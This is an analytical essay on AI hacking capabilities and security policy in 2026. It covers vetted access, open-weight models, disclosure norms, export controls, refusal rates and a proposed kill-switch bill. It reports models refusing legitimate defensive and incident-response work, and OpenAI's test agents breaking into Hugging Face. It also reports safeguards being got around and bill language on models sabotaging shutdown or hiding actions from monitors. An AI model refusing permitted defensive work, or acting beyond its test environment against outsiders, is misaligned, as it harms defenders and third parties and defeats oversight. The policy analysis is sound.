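Under vetted access, a private company decides who gets protection early. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a commentator's essay, complains that every leading developer now has a model the public can't use. All of Glasswing's outside launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and most are among the world's richest companies and could already afford large security teams.

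Anthropic's best answer is that these companies also protect the people who use their products. The engineering firm runs an operating system, a browser and networking equipment made by others, so when their makers fix a flaw, the firm gets the patch without applying for access. A day of defensive work would do more good on a common operating system than on one firm's website. That justifies starting with the large software makers, but doing so does much less to protect the firm's own website or a badly configured file server, because no outside company will patch those.

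OpenAI has opened its programme more widely. In April it set out to expand the programme from a small trial to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. A firm's administrator could apply for Daybreak Blue with a paid account, proof of identity and a physical security key. Daybreak Red takes applications only from businesses, which excludes most researchers who work alone. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the security of others, which is a sensible way to spread the benefit but favours large organisations. Instead of applying, a firm could hire one of the security companies in Daybreak, such as Sophos or Cloudflare, which will use the models to protect their customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. The firm would then depend on that company's prices and priorities.

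Maintainers of free software are in a harder position, since large companies rely on their code but often don't pay for it. Anthropic lets them apply for access through a separate open-source programme, and Blockchain News reports that more than 30 projects, including Python, have joined Daybreak. But a small library that thousands of programs use may have no one with time to apply, and a partner that scans it may just send its only maintainer more reports.

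The delay for other countries is partly deliberate. Anthropic argues that the new hacking abilities make it more important for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". A government outside that group still receives patches for common operating systems, but it can't count on help with the software that runs its own tax office or power grid. Even an allied government depends on an American company to grant it access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing, but it still runs the programme itself, which it expanded in October.

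## The case for open models and open security research

Opponents of restriction don't think a company or a government should choose the defenders. They include security researchers, maintainers of open-source software, and companies that build or use *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. More than 270 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026), which argues that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability. The signers include Google and OpenAI, which keep the weights of their own strongest models private.

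### Why defenders want the same tools

Nearly every organisation has computers to protect and few people attack them, so a tool available to everyone reaches far more defenders than attackers. Most of these defenders will never go through a vetting programme. According to Verizon figures cited in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. About a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability.

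But a criminal can use one exploit against thousands of firms, and a free model doesn't help the engineering firm's administrator if nobody there has time to run it. In a July statement, Anthropic called it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. Its example was biology, where a defence against a new virus can take years, whereas a software maker can sometimes patch a flaw within days.

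The advocates' stronger argument is that a firm doesn't need to examine its file server's code if somebody else does, and a model that anyone can run and adapt lets more people look. Aisle, a bug-hunting company, told Axios that it combines commercial models with open ones trained on its own expertise, and that it can search well-defended code at a fraction of the cost of brute-force methods. The benefit then depends on how many people find and report flaws, and on whether software makers act on the reports.

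### Full and coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have argued about secrecy for decades. In the early 1990s, a researcher who privately reported a flaw often got no reply or a legal threat, and users stayed exposed to anyone else who found it. Some researchers turned to *full disclosure*, publishing all the details of a flaw immediately, often with a working exploit, so that users could protect themselves and the software's maker had to act. Makers replied that this helped criminals attack before a patch existed. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for several destructive worms.

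Under *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher reports a flaw to the software's maker first and publishes it once a patch is out. This protects users only if the maker writes a patch, and a maker that faces no publicity can delay indefinitely. Deadlines settled much of the disagreement over disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and makers, set a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, chose 90 days in 2014. It later began waiting another 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch first.

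Under Project Zero's terms, the researcher who crashed the file server in March would have published the details of the flaw in June, 30 days after the maker released its patch in May. The firm's administrator didn't install the patch until July. A deadline stops the maker from stalling, but it can't make users update, and the patch itself can reveal the flaw, as Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008.

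Some of the companies that restrict models accept this history. In a description of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic agrees that finding flaws and responsibly publishing them helps defenders more than attackers. But the settlement that researchers reached stops short of full openness, because it gives the software's maker a head start, much as vetted access gives one to approved defenders. The maker's head start ends on a known date, while the AI company decides how long approved defenders keep theirs.

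### The Wassenaar controls on "intrusion software"

Researchers who distrust regulation often cite the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which countries agree on a list of weapons and *dual-use* goods (those useful for both protection and harm) that should need an export licence. Each member applies the list through its own law. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that the Arab Spring had revealed how repressive governments used Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, when the forum had 41 members, Britain and France persuaded the others to add "intrusion software" to the list.

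The definition of intrusion software covered software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" or to defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted or changed data, or made a program follow outside instructions. The controls applied to whatever people used to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. The apparent purpose was to let researchers keep exchanging malware samples while governments controlled the sellers of spying kits.

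Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, objected that researchers make progress by sharing automated tools, which the arrangement's list controlled. It covered systems that generate exploits, like the one Avgerinos and colleagues built in 2011, and a Microsoft library that companies use to patch and monitor running programs. Bratus and colleagues argued that the drafters had mistaken a technique for one of its uses, and proposed controlling software that secretly sends a person's data elsewhere, because spying requires receiving data.

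The American version went further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. The bureau, which handles export licences for the US Commerce Department, said the rule would cover penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The bureau would normally refuse a licence for anything with zero-day exploit capabilities. According to Hinck, a researcher might have needed a licence to send an exploit abroad, or even to show it to a foreign colleague in the United States. So many security companies, researchers and civil liberties groups objected that the department withdrew the proposal.

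American negotiators failed to change the international wording in 2016 and succeeded in December 2017. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and advised the delegation, wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* (The Hill) that the old text could have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. The new text narrowed the software controls to programs specially designed to command and control intrusion software, and excluded updates that a system's owner had authorised. It also exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

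The United States introduced its own rule in October 2021, with a licence exception for authorised cybersecurity exports (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Information Security Controls*, 2021). The rule's definition of vulnerability disclosure, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2021), covers communication with those responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix. The exemption therefore depends on who receives the information and why, because the code alone isn't enough to determine whether an export is harmful.

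The episode is strong evidence that a rule aimed at spyware sellers can also apply to defenders, and that correcting it can take four years. It is weaker evidence of how much damage such a rule does, because the United States never enforced the 2015 version and most of the harms its critics described were predictions. The critics won narrower controls, which Moussouris called progress, but did not get the controls removed.

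Moussouris saw the same mistake in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos after reports that researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argued that the reported behaviour, fixing flawed code and testing the fix, was ordinary defensive work. Dozens of practitioners signed a letter of protest, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The government soon lifted the controls, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with stricter filters.

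### When safeguards refuse defenders

A filter receives a request but usually no information about who sent it or what the sender is allowed to do. An administrator investigating a break-in and the intruder who caused it may ask the same question about the same piece of code.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models refused 12.2 percent of 2,390 legitimate requests from a US college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The figure counts deflections and uselessly vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8 percent for requests to strengthen a system's defences and 34.3 percent for requests to analyse malicious software, but zero for requests to analyse logs. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest.

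Models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that included such a statement, and 13.7 percent of the same requests after the researchers removed it. Developers have reason not to trust the statement, because an attacker can type it too, but it shouldn't count against an honest user.

All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. The suspicious words also account for fewer of the refusals than the headline comparison suggests. The percentages imply that only about one request in twenty contained those words, and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without them. The test included no hostile requests, so it can't show how many attacks the same refusals would have stopped.

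Newer models have refused to help defenders during a real incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. According to Fortune (2026), these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

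Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and taking apart malicious software among the benign uses that Fable 5's filters are not supposed to block. But it set the filters to stop some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and it made this "safety margin" wider than for earlier models. Moussouris objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the filters now interrupt routine coding and debugging, which is the daily work of defence. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, recounts in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to complete a security review of his team's own open-source project, so the team used two open-weight models instead.

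Supporters of vetted access can answer that these cases call for better checks on users, because a company that doesn't know who is asking can find out in advance. Hugging Face did not object to safeguards on hosted models in general, and OpenAI has since invited the company to join its vetted programme. But ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* points out that before the attack Hugging Face fitted neither of the qualifying categories, cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, and that nobody can know who the next target will be. To help a victim it hadn't already approved, a programme would have to approve it within hours.

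Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It reported that the hosted models it first tried blocked its incident response work, but it did not test a version for vetted users. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the company could respond only because it had open models.

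### Dependence on a few companies

The June shutdown is also the best evidence for the claim that closed models concentrate power. A government order aimed at foreign use took the models away from everyone, including defenders who relied on them. Nobody can withdraw an open model that a firm has already downloaded. The July letter adds that a handful of closed models creates single points of failure, since outsiders can't see when one of them has a fault.

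According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power but thinks open models only partly solve the problem, because they still need costly computing to train and run. His argument is strong for training but weaker for running the models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight.

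Those prices, however, are for models on a developer's servers. An organisation that wants to keep its data private has to buy or rent its own machines, and for some that will be worth the expense. The log of a break-in can contain working passwords and customers' records, and Hugging Face said a second benefit of using GLM-5.2 was that none of this data left its systems. But a developer could meet a hospital's similar concern by licensing it a model to run on its own servers, without releasing the model publicly, though there is some risk that a thief would copy it. Privacy is therefore a better argument against offering models only through the developer's servers than for releasing them to the public.

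### Where the comparison with AI fails

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe notes that people feared strong encryption, fuzzing and other dual-use security software, and says the argument for defenders won each time because it was correct. Moussouris draws a similar lesson from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and companies shipped weak encryption that attackers could exploit.

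Publishing a flaw gives attackers one opportunity, which shrinks as users install the patch, but attackers can use a released model on any software, including software that nobody has examined yet, and no patch can remove the model's abilities. A developer that finds its hosted model more dangerous than expected can tighten the filters, ban users or take the model down. AISI warns that for open weights those options "are lost permanently", since users can strip out the safeguards and pass on copies. The July letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

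Moussouris replies that "the models' capabilities are not what make them dangerous. The bugs are." This is partly right, because a model can't exploit a flaw that the owner has already fixed. Like open models, fuzzers were general-purpose and couldn't be recalled once released, and defenders adapted to them. But a skilled person still had to write the exploit for a flaw that a fuzzer found, whereas an agent can attempt it alone, so that precedent supports releasing tools that find flaws more than it supports releasing models that also exploit them.

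A mistaken restriction is also easier to reverse than a mistaken release. The export controls on Fable 5 ended within weeks, though the Wassenaar wording took years to fix, and any restriction hampers defenders while it lasts. The advocates' case is strongest for models that add little to what attackers already have and weakest for a model far ahead of all others. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. Anthropic says that it has never sought a ban on open weights and that it wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

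### What to publish about AI attacks

Researchers who study AI attacks have to decide what to publish. When they find a specific flaw, they can follow coordinated disclosure, as Carlini and colleagues did with the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found. After Hugging Face closed the route an intruder had used to get in, it described that route in general terms.

Benchmarks are harder to publish safely, because no patch can remove the risk of releasing one. Publishing a set of hacking tasks lets outsiders check a company's claims about its model, but developers can also use the tasks for training, as Zhuo and colleagues did. If the solutions are published too, an agent can look up the answer instead of attacking its target. Leaving out the solutions does little harm, because others can still run the tasks. If the tasks are also withheld, readers have to trust the tester. AISI's comparison of open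 and closed models takes a middle course. It describes the skills and difficulty levels it tests and reports scores and costs, but does not give the steps of the attack on its simulated company.

The case for withholding agent designs has weakened. If scaffolds matter less as models improve, as Deng and colleagues concluded, publishing one gives attackers little help. Closed weights also rule out some research. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) compares ordinary open-weight models with versions altered to refuse less, to learn how refusals affect security work. Outsiders can't make such versions of a hosted model. The paper cautions that the altered versions are not a clean comparison.

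Anthropic invites researchers to privately report ways around a model's safeguards, and has drafted a scale that rates their severity from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a method adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. A method that gets a model to find a software flaw scores high if nothing else could have found the flaw, but drops to zero once every scanner detects it. The same reasoning supports publishing what any existing tool already supplies, since there is little point in withholding it.

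Private reporting also has drawbacks. In June, Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read one of the papers on Fable 5's safeguards. The specialists who signed the letter against the export controls had to dispute the government's decision without seeing that paper.

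## The case that the danger is overstated

A number of security practitioners and academics doubt the assumption behind calls for restriction, that AI models will soon make attacks much more common or more damaging. Some think developers exaggerate what their models can do. Others accept that the models have these abilities but expect little to change, because most attackers get in without new exploits and face other obstacles. Tests can settle what the models are able to do, but not how much more crime will follow.

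### Reactions to Mythos Preview

Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, called Anthropic's April 2026 announcement "very much a PR play", according to *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (Security Point Break, 2026). In an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he said many smaller models are just as capable. He described existing systems as "superhumanly good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and objected to the claim that Mythos Preview was a leap beyond them.

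In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared the scores of Mythos Preview (83.1 percent) and Claude Opus 4.6 (66.6 percent) on the CyberGym benchmark and saw "solid incremental progress". But CyberGym tests only whether a model can crash a program when given a description of a known flaw, so a model can get much better at writing exploits without scoring much higher.

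Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, expected Mythos Preview to find a long list of flaws in it, but the model found one vulnerability of low severity. He called the model's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, replies that curl is among the most thoroughly audited programs, and that Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the 423 security bugs that Firefox's developers fixed in April. Curl's auditing doesn't fully explain the result, however. In a comment on the essay, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the bug-hunting company Aisle, points out that his company's system later found six vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos Preview had missed.

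### Whether smaller models could find the same flaws

Fort also produced the most widely cited challenge to Anthropic. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports giving eight small, cheap models the exact function that contained a flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. All eight recognised the flaw, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, even with a hint. He acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on how well the models would do if they had to search a whole program.

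Other testers gave the models less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the right file without a hint, and then the function alone. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* gave two models the right file. Each model divided the file into sections, and a separate agent examined each section. Fort later repeated the FreeBSD test in *System Over Model* with the whole file and general guidance on common memory flaws.

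| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The flawed function, with context and sometimes hints | All eight models found it | One of eight models explained it fully |
| Semgrep, file | The right file | One of five models partly explained it, in two of eight tries | One of five models partly explained it, in one of eight tries |
| Semgrep, function | The flawed function | Two of five models partly explained it in every try | No model explained it fully more than twice in eight tries |
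| Vidoc Security | The right file | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in every run | Opus 4.6 found it in three of three runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Fort, second test | The right file | Five of six models found it in at least two of three runs | Fort reports no success |

Every test in the table specified at least which file the model should read, whereas Mythos Preview had the whole program to search. Specifying the file helped less than it might seem, because Anthropic's scaffold also assigned a separate agent to each file. Someone who can afford to scan every file doesn't need to know in advance which one is flawed, but must still sort real flaws from false alarms. When Fort gave six of his models the patched FreeBSD function, only one correctly called it safe in all three runs. When his second system made the models review their findings repeatedly, five of six passed.

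Fort also scanned the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, without telling the model where to look. The scan produced hundreds of possible bugs. He examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and some were real and previously unfixed. All the experiments that weekend cost less than $100.

Semgrep and Vidoc Security gave Opus 4.6 the same OpenBSD file, and it succeeded in none of Semgrep's eight tries and all three of Vidoc's. Dividing the file into sections probably explains much of the difference, which supports Fort's view that the system around a model matters a great deal. Other reproductions were less clear-cut. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both models at first appeared to miss the FreeBSD flaw, though a second run complicated that result. APNIC's *Finding zero days with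 any model* (2026) describes a reproduction of the OpenBSD flaw in which a person had to steer the model.

Older models could also write some exploits. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, outside researchers had Opus 4.6 write two working exploits for the FreeBSD flaw in about four hours, nine days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. FreeBSD had already published the flaw, so the model did not have to find it.

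These results weaken the case for restricting one model, but they don't show that AI hacking is harmless. If cheap models can find the same flaws, more attackers can find them too. Vidoc Security draws this conclusion itself and tells defenders to prepare.

### What later tests overtook

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. Some sceptics had found it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because testers had used an earlier, weaker version than the one Anthropic released to Glasswing's members.

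Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. The number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, so older models might have found many of them for the same money. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* later compared models on one class of web flaw. Mythos came 15th of 17 in the share of known flaws it found, although Semgrep scored it by a different method from the others. The sceptics therefore have a reasonable case that Anthropic overstated Mythos's advance in finding flaws, but a poor case that it overstated the advance in exploits.

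In 2024 or 2025, a sceptic could reasonably have predicted that language models would find bugs but fail to write exploits for well-defended software. Anthropic's tests still supported this in early 2026, when the company put Opus 4.6's success rate at writing exploits unaided near zero. Cheng and colleagues report that by May, Mythos Preview had used 21 of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code to take full control in tests.

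Agents have also completed a long simulated intrusion, despite a prediction that they would lose their way. According to Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated company network in at least one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending that network. Cheng and colleagues found that the doubling time for the simulated money Anthropic's models could steal from flawed financial programs had shortened from 1.1 months to 0.7, though Anthropic had expected in 2025 that this growth would eventually level off.

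Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early users still needed considerable expertise to direct the models and check their results. That could change with the next model. A better model wouldn't refute the arguments about attackers' habits and incentives, because those don't depend on test scores.

### Who profits from the alarm

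Companies that warn about AI hacking often sell the models, protection against them, or both. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, argue that alarming claims attract investment by making the technology look powerful, and encourage regulation that only large companies can afford to follow. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Anthropic may have published its claims about Mythos Preview to build interest before its share offering, while the model was not yet ready for release. The usual reply is that withholding a valuable model loses revenue. In June, Anthropic released a public model of the same class, which is consistent with either account.

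Many of the sceptics also have commercial interests. Aisle competes with Anthropic in finding flaws, and Schneier advises Aisle, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. Vidoc Security ends its reproduction with an advertisement for its own product. Jeremiah Grossman, who argues that most vulnerabilities don't matter, runs Root Evidence, which helps companies identify the few that do. His *$5,000,000 Mythos-era Warranty* (2026) makes the same argument while offering a guarantee. Hughes and colleagues declare no competing interest.

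A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for outside confirmation, and the public record offers little. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* counted about 31 publicly recorded vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic by April, against roughly 3,000 more that the company claimed. The figures for Aisle were about 26 and 150. *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (Jericho, 2026) warns that models can invent vulnerabilities, so people must check every report. According to Penligent, Anthropic responds that reviewers, some from outside firms and some from Anthropic, confirmed 90.6 percent of 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious.

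The evidence on exploit writing is more independent. Academics at Carnegie Mellon and the security company Bugcrowd built the test, which uses 41 security flaws. Anthropic ran its own models on it but gave the test's creators the transcripts to verify. AISI does not sell AI models either.

### Stolen passwords and unpatched software

Attackers who can get an employee to type a password into a fake login page don't need an AI-written zero-day. Grossman (2026) says in *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn't Change a Thing* that most break-ins still start with deceptive emails, reused passwords, forgotten machines or vulnerabilities that are years old. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, says in *Security Experts Pour Cold Water On Claude Mythos Hacking Apocalypse* that "our adversaries have gotten really good without AI." David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security,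 told Fortune (2026) that finding more flaws isn't necessarily the most important problem.

The part of this argument about passwords is getting out of date. Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that exploited vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in for attackers, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. Grossman himself wrote in June that known vulnerabilities had been the most common way in since well before Mythos.

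The point about unpatched software still holds, but exploit writing matters too, because attackers also need exploits for known vulnerabilities. An agent that could write an exploit on the day the patch came out would have lengthened the engineering firm's exposure without discovering a new vulnerability. In *Mythos, memory loss, and the part infosec keeps missing*, TrustedSec rejects the idea that zero-days are now the average organisation's main problem, but expects models like Mythos to shorten the time between a flaw's publication and its use.

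Some criminals do rely on new flaws. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited vulnerabilities, reports that 56.4 percent of the vulnerabilities linked to ransomware in 2025 were discovered because attackers were already using them as zero-days. This is a share of vulnerabilities, not of attacks, so the new flaws could still account for little of the damage.

### The rest of the criminal's work

Hughes and colleagues think a lack of technical skill does not hold back most cybercrime, because criminals can already buy or copy ready-made scripts and exploits. Criminals spend much of their effort on dull work that tests of exploit writing don't measure, such as running accounts, managing customers, avoiding detection and turning what they steal into usable money.

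Simple arithmetic shows why it could matter. If a share *s* of a gang's work becomes *k* times faster, the number of attacks it can carry out in the same time grows by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose that exploits take a tenth of a gang's time. If AI cuts that to zero, the gang can carry out only about 11 percent more attacks. If AI also halves the time spent on everything else, the gang can carry out more than twice as many. The argument that other work is the bottleneck is therefore a reason to worry less about AI that produces exploits, but not about AI that does clerical work.

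Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, written over more than 15 years. They found that AI mostly helped people who already had skills, while beginners got more use from ready-made scripts. From January 2026, forum members widely adopted Claude for programming, but mainly for ordinary code, and many finished a project and then found they couldn't make money from it. AI had more effect on fraud, fake accounts and spam. The researchers found no major disruption of the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026, and their main advice to policymakers is "don't panic".

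The researchers could read only forums that anyone can join, so they may have missed closed groups, and they did not study organised crime or governments. They answer that useful tools would probably have produced a visible market. That is plausible for tools criminals want to sell, but less so for a method a skilled gang wants to keep to itself. Governments that spy or sabotage also do not need to launder money. And no criminal was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the obstacles criminals face offered no protection.

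Hughes and colleagues also believe safeguards kept some schemes from growing. Forum members complained that ways around the safeguards rarely worked for more than a week.

### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

Grossman estimates that attackers have exploited only 1 to 2 percent of known vulnerabilities. He argues that they choose the few that are profitable, so the discovery of thousands of new flaws doesn't mean there will be more attacks.

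In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined how often attackers had exploited vulnerabilities found with AI's help. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted research, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings, of which 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited one. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", though he doesn't call the risk imaginary.

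His figures can't show how often attackers find flaws with AI. Researchers reported the 1,061 flaws and took credit for them, often so that someone could fix them, while a criminal who finds a zero-day keeps it secret. The count is good evidence against treating every AI discovery as a future attack, but weak evidence about what attackers could do with the same models.

Grossman suggests two reasons why attackers ignore most flaws. Their existing methods may work well enough, in which case cheaper exploits would change little until defences improve. Or there may be too few attackers to use every flaw already open to them, in which case AI agents could do the extra work. Garrity found little sign of that in the first half of 2026. The number of published vulnerabilities rose 45 percent from the previous six months, but attackers exploited only about 200 within a month of publication, roughly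 as many as in 2024 and 2025. He warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces much later. The median time from a vulnerability's publication to its confirmed exploitation did fall, from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

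## The case for binding government control

Garrity's figures cover past attacks, but people who want binding rules worry more about the next models and who decides whether to release them. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked that "the government, not AI companies" set enforceable safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, because companies can withdraw from voluntary ones.

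### Why companies might not restrain themselves

A company that sells a hacking model keeps the revenue, but most of the damage from misuse falls on outsiders such as the engineering firm. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of later is worth *B* to its developer, that misuse in the meantime would cause damage *D* with probability *p*, and that the developer expects to pay a share α of any damage through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer gains from an early release if

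B > αpD

but if nobody else benefits, society gains only if *B* > *pD*. With invented figures, let the early release be worth $100 million and carry a 1 percent chance of $30 billion in damage. The expected damage is then $300 million. A developer that expects to pay a tenth of it counts only $30 million, and releases the model.

This calculation leaves out what defenders gain from an early release, and that gain may be large enough to justify the release. The calculation also supports making developers pay for more of the damage, a milder remedy than government control. But a victim would first have to show which model the attacker used, and attackers hide their tools.

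Competition also discourages developers from delaying a release. A developer that expects a rival to sell a similar model next month would expect to lose sales by waiting and prevent little harm. Every developer can reason this way even if all of them would prefer a common delay, which a law can impose on all of them.

OpenAI's record gives some support to both sides. The company delayed Astra in August though no law required it, but by November it was giving vetted users no early access to a new model. OpenAI may have grown more confident in its safeguards, or it may have been unwilling to lose customers. Outsiders can't tell which, and supporters of regulation see that as a reason to compel disclosure.

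### What governments can do that companies can't

An intelligence agency knows which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting and what its own hackers can do. It can use that knowledge to test a model but can't share it with the model's developer. Secret tests also stay out of training data and remain useful for longer. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, US agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring the most advanced models. By then, the leading developers were objecting to the government's existing tests, which were largely improvised.

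The government has also shown that it can stop a model. In June, its export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to everyone. Few people in Congress treated this as a good precedent. One critic quoted in *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) said such decisions "shouldn't turn on a single directive issued at 5 pm on a Friday". Part of the case for a statute is that it would restrain officials as well as companies, by setting out in advance when the government may act and how a company can appeal.

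### Accidents during testing

Models being tested at OpenAI in July 2026, and at AISI, acted against real outside parties. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI tightened the security of its testing and said this would slow its research. OpenAI had also paused a pre-release model after a separate incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. These accidents strengthen the argument about outsiders, who had no say in the tests. They don't show that governments would be more careful, because AISI, a government body, had such an accident too.

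Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for rules on containing models during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and named the OpenAI incident as an example of the danger. But their draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the incident helped the bill without inspiring it.

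The bill applies to companies that host AI systems for others, earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing to develop them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a shutdown or a milder step. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company under an order could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could also go to a federal appeals court.

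Under the bill, a serious incident includes a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. None of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception no longer applied once OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the incident its sponsors cite may not count as a serious incident.

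Even if the bill had covered the incident, its deadline might have changed little, because OpenAI confirmed its models' role ten days after the break-in began. The bill would make more difference if a company preferred to say nothing.

The bill is poorly suited to ordinary crime. If a gang used a hosted model to rob a thousand small firms, no single loss would come near $100 million, and it isn't clear whether the losses would add up to one incident. Officials could also use the emergency power only after an incident, so they couldn't use it to hold back a model that had failed a test.

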